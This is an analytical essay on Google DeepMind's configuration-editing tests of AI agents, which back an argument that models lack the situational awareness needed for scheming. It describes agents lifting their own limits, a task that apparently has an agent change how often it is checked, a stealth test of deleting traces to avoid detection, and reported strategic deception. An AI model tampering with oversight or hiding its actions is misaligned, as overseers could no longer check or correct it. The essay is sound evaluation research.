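# Situational awareness or exploration skill: what configuration-editing tests of AI agents measure

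## How the tasks work and what a model must do to pass

Configuration-editing tests are safety tests for AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in steps, running a command or calling another tool, reading the result, and using it to choose the next action. The evaluators give the agent an ordinary assignment, but one of the agent's own settings makes the assignment impossible to finish. They do not tell the agent about the setting. The agent passes if it finds out what is wrong, changes the setting and then does the work.

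Google DeepMind has run a suite of eleven challenges, most of them of this type, on its Gemini models since 2025. The company is worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that a misaligned model would need a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a very capable human to do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Failures on the tests therefore support an inability argument, the argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability needed to cause the harm.

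### Scaffolds, settings and stand-in tests

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that prompts the model, runs the tool calls it writes and returns the results. Google DeepMind's scaffold for Gemini 3 Pro is a controller that runs in a loop. At each step, it prompts the model to review what it has just observed, check its plan and make a single tool call. If the call is malformed, the controller sends back the error and lets the model try again, for up to five attempts, before the step fails.

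Most software reads its settings, such as a time limit, a folder or a language, from a text file called a configuration file. Agents have such files too, and in these tests the file limits what the agent can do. The file is stored on the computer where the agent is working, so the agent can open and rewrite it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup as an agent on a Linux system with access to configuration files and, in some tasks, to its own code. Editing the configuration changes the conditions under which the model runs but not the model itself.

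Evaluators cannot directly observe whether a model would be able to undermine its developers in earnest, so they use proxy tasks, whose results stand in for the ability they cannot observe. Schools do the same when they treat an exam mark as a measure of mathematical ability. But if a pupil who reads poorly gets a low mark on a maths exam full of long word problems, the cause may be the reading. Reading is then a confound, a second ability or condition that changes the score and that people can mistake for the one they meant to measure. A strong confound lowers what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

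### What Google means by situational awareness

The eleven challenges are a proxy for situational awareness. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what it will do when a model acquires them, gives the current definition: a model's "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting". Such details would include the software around the model, its permissions, the limits that apply to it, and who or what checks its output.

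The definition is part of a threshold that Google DeepMind calls a Tracked Capability Level. The threshold combines situational awareness with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company would then regularly assess the remaining risk, including the risk from its own staff's use of the model.

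"Discover" is a fairly recent choice of word. In November 2025, Google DeepMind still wrote of an ability to "work out and use" the relevant details. The change may not matter, but the two verbs suggest different things. Working something out sounds like inferring it from information one already has, while discovering it can include a lot of searching through folders. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes the purpose of the challenges more narrowly still, as determining whether a model can reason about itself as an agent embedded in a deployment setting, and act on that in service of a goal.

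These descriptions can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. An agent might understand that a setting is holding it back, but look in the wrong directory until it runs out of steps. By the Framework's wording, it lacks some of the ability in question because it failed to discover a relevant detail of its deployment, but by the stated purpose of the challenges, it reasoned about itself correctly and only searched badly. Much of the disagreement over how to interpret these tests comes from people having different descriptions in mind.

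### The Max Tokens task

Google DeepMind describes one configuration task, "Max Tokens", in some detail. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word in English. The agent's configuration severely limits how many tokens it can output at a time, and its assignment requires more than the limit allows. According to the company, the agent can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own configuration.

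As a hypothetical example, suppose the cap is 200 tokens and the assignment is a 1,000-word report. The agent's output stops at the 200th token, probably mid-sentence, and the same thing happens if it tries again. If the cutoff falls inside a tool call, the call is incomplete, and a scaffold like the one used for Gemini 3 Pro will return a format error. The error shows that the call was malformed, but it may not indicate that a setting in a file is the cause.

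An agent in this position can write a shorter report, but that fails the assignment. It can try to write the report in pieces and join them, as many programmers would, but Google DeepMind says only the edit leads to success, so the task has to block that approach. Or it can find the entry in its own settings that holds the number 200, replace it with something like 4,000, and write the report in one go. Until the new value takes effect, the cap applies to everything the agent writes, including the command that makes the edit. A one-line substitution will fit within a tight cap, but an agent that rewrites the whole file may be cut off before it finishes.

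Google DeepMind also has an easier version of the task, for which it published no results in the Gemini 3 Pro report. In that version, the prompt tells the agent to edit /home/agent/config.json to lift the restriction. Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning about this prompt, took it to be probably "a test of my ability to modify my own environment/constraints". Google DeepMind quotes the passage in a discussion of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The easier prompt identifies the cause of the problem, the location of the file and the fact that the evaluators want an edit, so the agent only has to make the change and write its long answer. Any difficulty in the standard version therefore lies mostly in working out those three things.

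### Six steps to a pass

An agent that passes Max Tokens has to get through roughly six steps.

1. It notices that the task is blocked. It has to see that its text broke off, and not take the fragment for a finished answer. This is general skill, the same attention to results that an agent needs whenever a command fails.
2. It traces the block to its own settings. A full disk, a bug in a tool or a badly worded assignment could also explain a failure, and the agent has to consider that it is itself a program running under limits that somebody chose. This step needs self-knowledge.
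3. It finds the file. That means listing directories, searching for likely names, opening candidates and recognising the right entry. An agent would do exactly the same to find the settings of a web server.
4. It decides to change the setting. Partly this is a matter of understanding, since the agent must see that a higher cap would free it to finish. Partly it is a matter of disposition: nobody has told the agent to touch the file, and it has to be willing to do so anyway.
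5. It edits the file correctly, with the right entry, a sensible value and no stray comma that makes the file unreadable. General skill again.
6. It finishes the assignment. Once the cap is gone the agent still has to remember what it was doing and produce the long output, and this too has nothing to do with knowledge of itself.

So four of the six steps need only the ordinary skills of a coding agent. Only the step where the model traces the block to its own settings clearly depends on self-knowledge, though the decision to make the change partly depends on it too.

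A real run would be less tidy than this list. An agent may well begin by listing the files around it, as many do out of habit, and find config.json before anything has gone wrong. If it opens the file and sees a very low limit on output tokens, it has almost diagnosed the problem with very little self-knowledge. An agent that knows how scaffolds usually work may instead guess at once that an output limit is to blame and go straight to the most likely location, with hardly any searching. Exploration and self-knowledge can therefore substitute for each other to some extent, and two agents can pass the same task using quite different strengths.

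A little arithmetic shows what this means for scores. Write p₁ for the chance that the agent completes the first step, p₂ for the chance that it completes the next one given that it completed the first, and so on. The chance of a pass is the product:

P(pass) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

An agent that completes each of the six steps 90 percent of the time passes only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). It can therefore fail nearly half its attempts without having a serious weakness.

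Three hypothetical models each complete five steps perfectly but succeed at the remaining one only one time in ten. Model A rarely suspects its own settings. Model B suspects them at once but rarely finds the file. Model C always finds and understands the file but decides not to edit it nine times out of ten. Over 50 attempts, the number Google DeepMind ran for nearly every model in its Gemini 3 Pro results, all three would pass about five times. Only Model A has the deficit the test was designed to detect, and Model C may be behaving as its developers would like.

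High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. A model must complete every step to pass, so one that passes 98 percent of the time must complete each step at least 98 percent of the time, unless it has found a shortcut. A low score shows only that the model often fails somewhere in the sequence, not which step is responsible.

Evaluators can try to find where a run failed by reading its transcript, the record of what the agent reasoned and did. Google DeepMind samples transcripts across its agent tests and uses automated analysis to look for twelve kinds of failure, including hallucinations, trouble with tool calls, and error messages caused by the test environment rather than the agent's mistakes. The main aim is to catch spurious failures and bugs in the tests. Such checks are good at detecting malfunctioning tests, but they would probably not flag a run in which everything worked and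 the agent gave up before it reached the right folder.

### The eleven tasks

Max Tokens is one of eleven challenges, which Barrett and colleagues sorted by what the agent has to do. By their count, nine require the agent to realise that it cannot complete its task unless it modifies a configuration file. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other involves getting information from logs, the records that programs keep of their own activity. The reviewers conclude that the suite contains about three distinct tests.

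Google DeepMind names six of the challenges in the text of two documents. The Gemini 3 Pro report names "max tokens", "read logs", "approved directories" and "faulty tool". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) adds "context size mod" and "oversight frequency", and lists them with max tokens as challenges that this model could solve almost every time in its Deep Think mode. Only one task in the suite concerns a tool and only one concerns logs, so the other four named challenges and the five not named here must be configuration tasks. For three of those four named challenges, what the setting controls can only be guessed from the name.

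| Task | What stands in the agent's way | What the agent has to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max tokens | A low cap on the length of each output | Raise the cap in its configuration | Google DeepMind's description |
| Context size mod | Probably a cap on how much text the agent can take in at once | Edit its configuration | The name and the reviewers' count |
| Approved directories | Probably a list of the only folders the agent may use | Edit its configuration | The name and the reviewers' count |
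| Oversight frequency | Probably a setting for how often something checks on the agent | Edit its configuration | The name and the reviewers' count |
| Faulty tool | A calculator that gives wrong results | Repair the tool | A published transcript and the reviewers' count |
| Read logs | Information that the agent does not have | Get it from the logs | The name and the reviewers' count |

The other configuration tasks involve much the same six steps, but deciding to make the edit may be far more serious in some than in others. Raising a cap on output length looks like a technical repair, which a helpful colleague might make without hesitation. If "oversight frequency" means what it sounds like, that task requires the agent to interfere with the checks on its own behaviour. A model could reasonably make the first edit and refuse the second, even though its self-knowledge and skill with files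 are the same in both cases. Adding a folder to an approved list would fall somewhere in between.

Only the faulty-tool and log tasks have no configuration file. In the faulty-tool task, the prompt tells the agent to solve problems with a calculator that gives wrong answers. The agent can see the errors without searching, but it must decide whether the evaluators want it to repair the tool or use it as it is. Gemini 3 Pro considers this question in a transcript that Google DeepMind published. The reviewers describe the challenge in the log task as getting access to information. If that is all it involves, the agent must know or guess that a record exists and read it, but does not have to change anything. That would make it the closest of the eleven tasks to a pure test of exploration.

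Google DeepMind has kept the suite at eleven challenges but changed how it classifies them. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists them under "deceptive alignment". The Gemini 3 Pro report, published three months later, treats them as exploratory evidence on misalignment and sets no fixed rule for what result would be acceptable. Situational awareness has been part of the Tracked Capability Level since April 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card (2026) reports that the model did not reach that level. The Gemini 3 documents are no longer Google's newest. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the model of that name came with a 217-page safety report.

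### What a failure could mean

Suppose an agent uses its full allowance of steps on Max Tokens, produces a string of truncated reports, and never changes its configuration. The evaluator records a failure, but inferring from it that the agent lacks an ability requires considering all six steps. Barrett and colleagues object that an agent with some situational awareness could fail because it lacks persistence or skill with tools, or because it chooses not to act on that awareness.

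That leaves three possible explanations for the failure. The model may not reason about its own situation, and so never infer that it may be limited. It may infer this but lack the skill with file searches and tools to find the setting and change it. Or it may have found the setting, understood what it does, and left it unchanged.

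## The case that failure shows inability, whatever its cause

A company deciding whether to release a model may not need to know which of these explanations is right. A model that cannot find the settings that limit it is poorly placed to undermine the people who chose them, whichever skill it lacks. This is probably the best reply to the complaint that the tests confuse self-knowledge with skill at searching files, and it follows from the argument that Google DeepMind uses the tests to support.

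### The inability argument

Scheming, as Google DeepMind uses the word, is both strategic and covert. An agent is scheming if it deliberately leaves a gap in a monitoring program and then reports that everything works. It is not scheming if it breaks the program by accident or openly refuses to work on it.

The argument, as Barrett and colleagues set it out in their external review, has two branches. The first is the claim that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. The second is that the model in question lacks at least one of them. Google DeepMind supports the first branch with published literature and its own analysis of possible threats, and the second with results on proxy tasks. Write H for severe harm through scheming, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient situational awareness:

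H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore, not H

The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of its two premises. Only one of the abilities has to be missing, so if a model clearly lacks situational awareness, the conclusion follows even if it is excellent at stealth.

The argument is attractive because it requires no assumptions about the model's goals. The reviewers acknowledge that proving a model is aligned would be much harder. Google DeepMind relied on this argument when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The company's experts agreed that such behaviour could occasionally affect people using real agents, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model's stealth and situational awareness were too weak. Failures on tasks like Max Tokens thus helped make a worrying finding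 about the model's behaviour acceptable.

It is fairly intuitive that a schemer would need some situational awareness. One of Google DeepMind's main sources for this is a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra, in which a model realises that it is in training, behaves well to win its developers' trust, and turns against them later. The model could hardly do this without knowing that it has developers. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the essay does not establish how much awareness the plan would take. The company says a schemer would need "basic" situational awareness but never defines the term precisely, so it is hard to say whether the eleven tasks require too much awareness or too little.

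### Why any missing skill would do

An agent trying to hide something from its developers would have to realise that software was recording its commands, find out where the records went, and find a file or permission that let it interfere, all without being told to look. Max Tokens requires a similar sequence of steps, although developers have more reason to protect a monitoring system than a cap on output. An agent that gets lost in its own working directory will probably fail to interfere with monitoring too.

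On this view, a safety team should care about the model's overall chance of passing, while its chance of completing each step mainly interests researchers who want to know how the model works.

Google DeepMind's "discover and use" definition fits this reading because it includes searching in the ability, so poor searching is no longer a confound. Similarly, a driving examiner treats a candidate who cannot see the road signs much like one who never learned what they mean, because neither should be driving.

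The reply works for the hypothetical Model A, which rarely suspects its own settings, and for Model B, which rarely finds the file. Model C is an exception because it always finds and understands the setting but usually decides to leave it alone. It can do everything the test involves, so its low score shows only what it tends to choose in that situation.

A low pass rate is also weaker evidence than the word "inability" suggests. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent opportunities (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind has noted that agents may have more opportunities to do harm than human employees. Failed attempts might alert somebody and reduce the model's chances, but a few clean passes in 50 attempts show that it can sometimes manage the task.

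### The October 2026 evidence review

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for the tasks in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including situational awareness. Three of them rated each study's construct validity, content validity (how much of the property the test covers) and external validity (how far the results carry over to other settings) as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided.

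Uuk and colleagues rated Google DeepMind's situational awareness tasks "reasonable" for construct and content validity and "caution" for external validity, higher ratings than any other study in their review received. Because the models mostly failed the tasks, the reviewers count the results as evidence against the capability. On this study alone, they would call situational awareness in current and near-future models "highly implausible", a phrase they use for the strength and direction of the evidence, not as a probability.

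Uuk and colleagues' main worry about other tests of situational awareness is memorisation. A model may recognise a public benchmark from its training data, or repeat a learned description of itself, without understanding its own circumstances. Configuration tasks largely avoid this problem, since an agent cannot lift a cap by reciting something. But memorisation produces false passes, and Google DeepMind mostly observed failures, which can be false if the agent is poor at searching for files. Uuk and colleagues do not discuss whether the agents failed because they could not find the file. Their rating therefore supports the broad reading, on which finding the file is part of situational awareness, better than it supports the claim that the models could not reason about themselves.

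The rating was also close. One of the three raters chose "caution" on each of construct validity and content validity. If a second rater had done so on either, the verdict on the study would have dropped to "weakly implausible". That is the overall verdict on situational awareness across all six studies of it, because two of the others offer usable evidence in the opposite direction. Situational awareness was also the only property whose verdict changed direction when the scoring was made stricter or more lenient, from "highly implausible" with strict raters to "weakly plausible" with generous ones.

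The evidence is also old. The review dates from October 2026, but its search for studies ended in August 2025. It covers models available up to the middle of 2025, which for these tasks means the generation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and does not cover Gemini 3 Pro or anything later.

Barrett and colleagues assessed the same tasks in April 2026 and found only weak support for the claim that a model lacks the situational awareness that matters in deployment. They disagree with Uuk and colleagues less than it might seem, because Uuk and colleagues also considered external validity the tasks' weakest point. The inability argument is most vulnerable on external validity.

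### When the deployment supplies the missing step

A candidate who fails a driving test because of poor eyesight may drive well with glasses. Similarly, an agent that fails a test because it cannot find a file may succeed in a deployment where it is given the file's location.

Barrett and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a scaffold gives a model, may describe the agent's tools and limits. An employee may give the agent internal security documents to help with a task. An agent with a memory can record what it learns about its surroundings in one session and use it in another, and no single session has to reveal enough to alarm a monitor. An agent that has been given a privileged account may not have to discover much. Google DeepMind's tasks mostly run in a single session, so they don't capture what an agent would learn over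 weeks of work.

The easier version of Max Tokens, which gives the configuration file's path in the prompt, shows how little help an agent might need. An ordinary setup guide containing the same path would also remove the need to search for the file, even if the guide didn't mention editing it.

The cause of a failure determines which prompts would help. Models A and B both pass one time in ten. If the prompt gives the path to the file, Model B, whose only weakness was searching, will pass every time. Model A will still rarely identify its settings as the problem, and would probably improve much less. A prompt that described the output cap without saying where to change it would help Model A and do little for Model B. A safety team that knows only the score cannot tell which model would be dangerous when deployed with either prompt.

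The reviewers overstate one point when they write that Google DeepMind tests the model in isolation from the system around it, since the company ran at least Gemini 3 Pro inside a scaffold. That setup is still much simpler than the realistic deployment the reviewers sketch, which has eleven components, including a memory store, access controls and human reviewers.

They conclude that lacking one of the two abilities is not enough to show that a model is safe. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could do harm using information somebody put in its context, and a model with situational awareness but no stealth could talk employees into relaxing their oversight. They recommend that the company show that the model lacks both abilities. Failures on the configuration tasks could then never establish safety by themselves, and the argument would fail for any model that clearly had situational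 awareness, however poor its stealth.

Barrett and colleagues also doubt that severe harm requires much stealth. They cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024 and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, though this loss is well below their $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they cannot show that a schemer would escape notice. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one change, accepted through ordinary channels, can do enormous damage before anyone reacts. An agent with the right access might therefore need less stealth than Google DeepMind assumes, and perhaps less knowledge of its own situation.

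### How long a failure remains informative

The next model may also be able to do the missing step. Programmers routinely find and correct settings that block a task, and AI companies want their agents to be good at this. Barrett and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem because the safety case depends on the absence of abilities that the developer is actively working to create. Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers found no measurable condition under which it would stop being valid.

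If poor searching explains most of the failures, better coding skills could eliminate them without any change in how models reason about themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode already almost never fails on three of the tasks, according to Google DeepMind's results.

Google DeepMind's answer is to give models help during testing and to test them repeatedly. Under its Framework, it aims to evaluate models with appropriate scaffolding, computing power and other aids, so that the results also apply to the systems people are likely to build with them. It assesses each new frontier model before the first external release, and assesses later versions if they are materially more capable and the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It also sets alert thresholds for its Critical Capability Levels, the abilities that could lead to severe harm. A model should cross an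 alert threshold some time before it reaches the level, which warns the company that the model might reach it before the next full assessment.

Repeated testing is a reasonable way to deal with improving models, since nobody has to rely on an old failure for long. But the Framework provides alert thresholds only for Critical Capability Levels, and situational awareness has not been part of one since April 2026. A model could therefore gain the missing skill between assessments without triggering one of these alerts.

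Google DeepMind also does not test every product separately. The *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* relies on the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, because that was the company's most generally capable model at the time. This makes sense for raw ability, since a weaker model is unlikely to pass where a stronger one fails. It works less well if a product's context and tools can supply the missing step. That hardly matters for a translation tool, but it could for a coding agent with access to company systems.

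### From an exploratory category to a Tracked Capability Level

The Gemini 3 Pro report used two Critical Capability Levels for misalignment, which was still an exploratory area. They were called Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2. At Level 2, the higher one, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control even if people monitored the relevant outputs, including the model's written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro reached neither level.

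Version 3.1 of the Framework kept Level 1's definition almost word for word and made it the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. Tracked levels concern significant but not severe harm, so the company in effect moved the same ability down a category. Level 2 has no direct successor. Misalignment now shares a domain with AI research and development, and that domain's Critical Capability Levels concern models that greatly speed up or automate AI development.

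The new level ranks lower but has more definite consequences. If a model reaches none of the Framework's levels, Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to the harms in question. Once a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, the company must conclude either that its safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. It must do this before it releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research. Further development alone requires neither conclusion, but the company must still judge that its security adequately protects the model against theft and tampering, or that the benefits of releasing the model for anyone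 to download outweigh the risks. The company must make a full safety case only when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

Google DeepMind can rely on what a model is unable to do only while the model is below the threshold. Once the model crosses it, the company has to argue from what the model would choose to do, or from how well people can monitor and restrain it. If clumsy file searching were all that kept a model below the threshold, a routine improvement in coding skill could force the company to change its argument.

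It is unclear how many tasks a model would have to pass to reach this level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary by a member of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the introduction of tracked levels but calls the definition of this one "notably vague". It says it is unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached the level. The level also requires stealth, so a model that passed all eleven situational awareness tasks could still fall short by failing the stealth tasks.

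## The case that failure shows weak exploration or tool use

The cause of a failure matters a great deal to anyone who wants to conclude that a model does not reason about its own situation, though it may not matter much if the only question is whether the model could undermine its developers today. The possibility that an aware agent searches badly is one of the main reasons Barrett and colleagues, in their external review, regard the failures as weak evidence.

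### The reviewers and their access

Six people carried out the review, each working on it about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. The paper has seven authors, six from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and one from SaferAI. The team had expertise in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, but some members had never worked on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

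The reviewers relied mainly on what Google DeepMind had published about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that the safety case covers. The company also clarified the intent of its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers ran no new experiments, although Google DeepMind had released its evaluations as open source. They therefore show that poor searching or tool use could explain the failures, but not how often it did.

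They also set a high bar by judging the safety case as support for a decision to deploy the model, though they acknowledged that Google DeepMind may have meant it only as exploratory research. They deliberately tried to show that the system was not safe. Safety engineers do this to counteract a developer's bias towards its own evidence, but it makes the review closer to an argument against the system's safety than to a neutral assessment.

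### Whether an aware model would have failed too

The team used a method called Assurance 2.0. Robin Bloomfield, one of its two inventors, co-wrote the review. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that good evidence must both fit a claim and distinguish it from its opposite.

Their example concerns a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether software has passed a test. Suppose the engineers checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of the software, but the requirements have changed since then. An oracle that is wrong about the new requirements could have done just as well in that check, so the check is no evidence that the oracle handles them correctly.

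The statistician I. J. Good proposed a measure of this idea, which grew out of wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. For a claim c and a piece of evidence e, it is

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | c) / P(e | not c) ]

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The fraction inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the evidence has no weight.

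In the configuration tasks, the claim (c) is that a model lacks situational awareness, and the evidence (e) is that it failed. A model without situational awareness would almost certainly fail, so P(e | c) is high. The dispute is over P(e | not c), the chance that a model with situational awareness would fail too. If that chance is also high, failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks situational awareness.

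Barrett and colleagues graded each claim in the safety case that rested on test results. The grade expressed how well the evidence separated the claim from rival claims, not how probable the claim was. They considered whether the tasks were a reasonable stand-in for the ability, whether the model really did perform poorly on them, and how far the results carried over to deployment. The five possible grades were strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

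They gave no numerical likelihoods in the main text because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tasks measured and whether the results transferred. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise usually prefer judgements such as "low" and "high" to numbers. Only two members of the team weighed the evidence in this way. They thought the exercise had forced them to examine it from several angles, but admit that "the outputs were not directly useful".

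### How an agent with situational awareness can fail

Besides persistence and skill with tools, the reviewers mention the ability to solve small problems as they arise. In Max Tokens, for example, an agent might correctly suspect its own settings and find the right file, but then change the wrong one of two similarly named entries and never check whether the change had any effect. It would receive the same score as an agent that never suspected anything.

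The reviewers reason similarly about one of Google DeepMind's stealth tests, a long strategic task called "strategic_rule_breaking". They give a poor result little weight because an agent weak at planning, exploration or carrying out individual steps would also do badly. They put more weight on "cover_your_tracks", in which the agent has to spot an opportunity for subversion, alter or delete the traces, and avoid detection. But that task also has several steps, and an unskilled agent could fail at any of them. The objection probably applies to more of the stealth results than the reviewers acknowledge.

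This argument also fits some failures better than others. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind's account of situational awareness includes seeking new information, so an agent that never thinks to look for its settings lacks part of the ability, but one that finds them and edits the wrong line does not. The account also includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, and the reviewers add that the tasks do not directly test everything in it. A model could know a lot about how companies deploy language models and never need to use that knowledge in the tasks.

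Some independent evidence suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had some awareness of its circumstances. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered a few questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation was part of an evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.76, which means that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 76 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 0.87.

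So the model in the safety case knew something about how tests differ from ordinary work, but that doesn't show it would blame its own configuration for a truncated report. The researchers told it what to look for, and they treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models and finds that they mostly do not correlate. If even these measures diverge, recognising a test may be a poor guide to whether an agent will trace a failure to its own settings. The 0.76 makes it hard to believe that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no situational awareness, but the model may still have lacked the kind that Max Tokens requires.

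### Awareness that develops during use

The reviewers also object to the idea that a model either has situational awareness or does not. A model may learn in training how AI systems work and how companies test them, but learn about its own deployment only once it is in use, from its prompts, tools and memory. Single-session tasks on a Linux system give it little time to learn about its deployment.

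Good's ratio shows why this weakens the evidence. Suppose a company has an agent with a memory work on its software for a month. The agent might never learn how its permissions work, or it might find them described in a setup guide in the third week and write them down. In either case it would probably fail a configuration task on its first day, so that failure is very little evidence of which case is true.

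Single-session tests are also common outside Google DeepMind. *Momento* (2026) and *MemoryArena* (2026), two benchmarks for agents with memory, both describe the reliance on single sessions as a gap in earlier benchmarks. MemoryArena's tasks depend on each other, so an agent must remember what it learned in earlier sessions to know exactly what to do in later ones. Neither benchmark tests whether agents learn about their own limits.

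How much this matters depends on the product. The setting of the tasks is fairly realistic for the many coding agents that work at a Linux command line, and an agent that starts every session with no memory is much like the one in the tests. The objection is stronger for an agent that manages somebody's email for a year. It also differs from the objection about tool use, because an agent that would learn about its settings in three weeks did lack that knowledge during the test. The evaluator was right to record that, but would be wrong to assume that the agent will still lack the knowledge later.

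### Moderate and weak confirmation

In their review of the situational awareness tasks, Barrett and colleagues find moderate confirmation that current models do not reliably notice a constraint and lift it, which is the behaviour the tasks measure. They find only weak confirmation that the models lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment. They also find only weak confirmation for the assumption linking these claims, that a model which fails the tasks lacks basic situational awareness.

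"Current models" has to mean the models that existed when Google DeepMind built its safety case around Gemini 2.5 Pro. The verdicts do not automatically apply to a later model that passes some of the tasks.

The moderate verdict looks too cautious. The reviewers explain that the failures are only moderately more likely if models lack the measured behaviour than if they are poor at using tools or acting as agents. But these explanations are compatible. A model that cannot edit a file properly does not reliably find and lift constraints either, so poor tool use would help explain why the narrow claim is true. A faulty test, a scaffold that held the model back, or deliberate underperformance could undermine the claim. If these are ruled out, a long record of failures comes close to establishing that the model did not reliably do what the tasks asked.

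The verdict that these failures are weak evidence of a lack of situational awareness is easier to defend, because poor tool use could also explain them. The reviewers still describe the failures as useful evidence, and think they are slightly more likely if a model lacks the awareness that matters in deployment than if it has it.

Slight support is of limited use in a long argument, however. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about cyberattacks in which seven components must all hold. Being 95 percent confident in the whole requires being about 99.3 percent confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The scheming argument has a different structure, but any step it depends on would need similarly strong support.

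### An illustrative calculation

Bloomfield and Rushby are wary of putting numbers on such judgements, but they recommend trying a range of values to see what difference they make. The numbers below are invented for that purpose and do not describe any real model.

Suppose that a model with both situational awareness and good exploration skills passes a configuration task 80 percent of the time, while a model with situational awareness but poor exploration skills passes 5 percent of the time. A model without situational awareness passes 2 percent of the time, perhaps because it finds the file by chance and changes it. Suppose also that a model with situational awareness has a 30 percent chance of having good exploration skills.

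The chance that an aware model fails is then

P(fail | aware) = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.725

and the chance that an unaware model fails is 0.98. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.725, or about 1.35. One failure therefore favours "no awareness" by about 1.35 to 1, which is very little, because most aware models would have failed as well.

Now suppose that an aware model has a 95 percent chance of having the skills:

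P(fail | aware) = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.2375

The ratio rises to 0.98 / 0.2375, or about 4.1 to 1. The test and its result are the same, and the ratio changes only because the evaluator can be more confident that an aware model would have known how to search.

Bayes' theorem turns these ratios into probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes it as connecting how likely a hypothesis makes the evidence with how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis. An evaluator multiplies the odds they gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio. If they start at even odds and see one failure, they should end up 57 percent confident that the model lacks situational awareness in the first case and 80 percent confident in the second.

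An evaluator can be confident after a test even if the test contributed little. An evaluator who was already 90 percent sure that the model lacked situational awareness would be about 92 percent sure after a failure with a likelihood ratio of 1.35. A report that gave only the 92 percent would make the test look far more informative than it was. For this reason, Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend measuring evidence by how much it changes one's confidence.

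### Why eleven tasks are not eleven pieces of evidence

Nine of Google DeepMind's eleven tasks follow the same pattern, and the reviewers refuse to count them as independent evidence. This weakens the argument that the small ratios from the eleven tasks can multiply into a large one.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues give a formula for what a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

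The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence in the claim C. The right side is large only if the second piece would be unlikely given the first alone, but likely if C is true. For example, a second witness to an accident adds a lot if she saw it from across the street, but hardly anything if she heard about it from the first witness.

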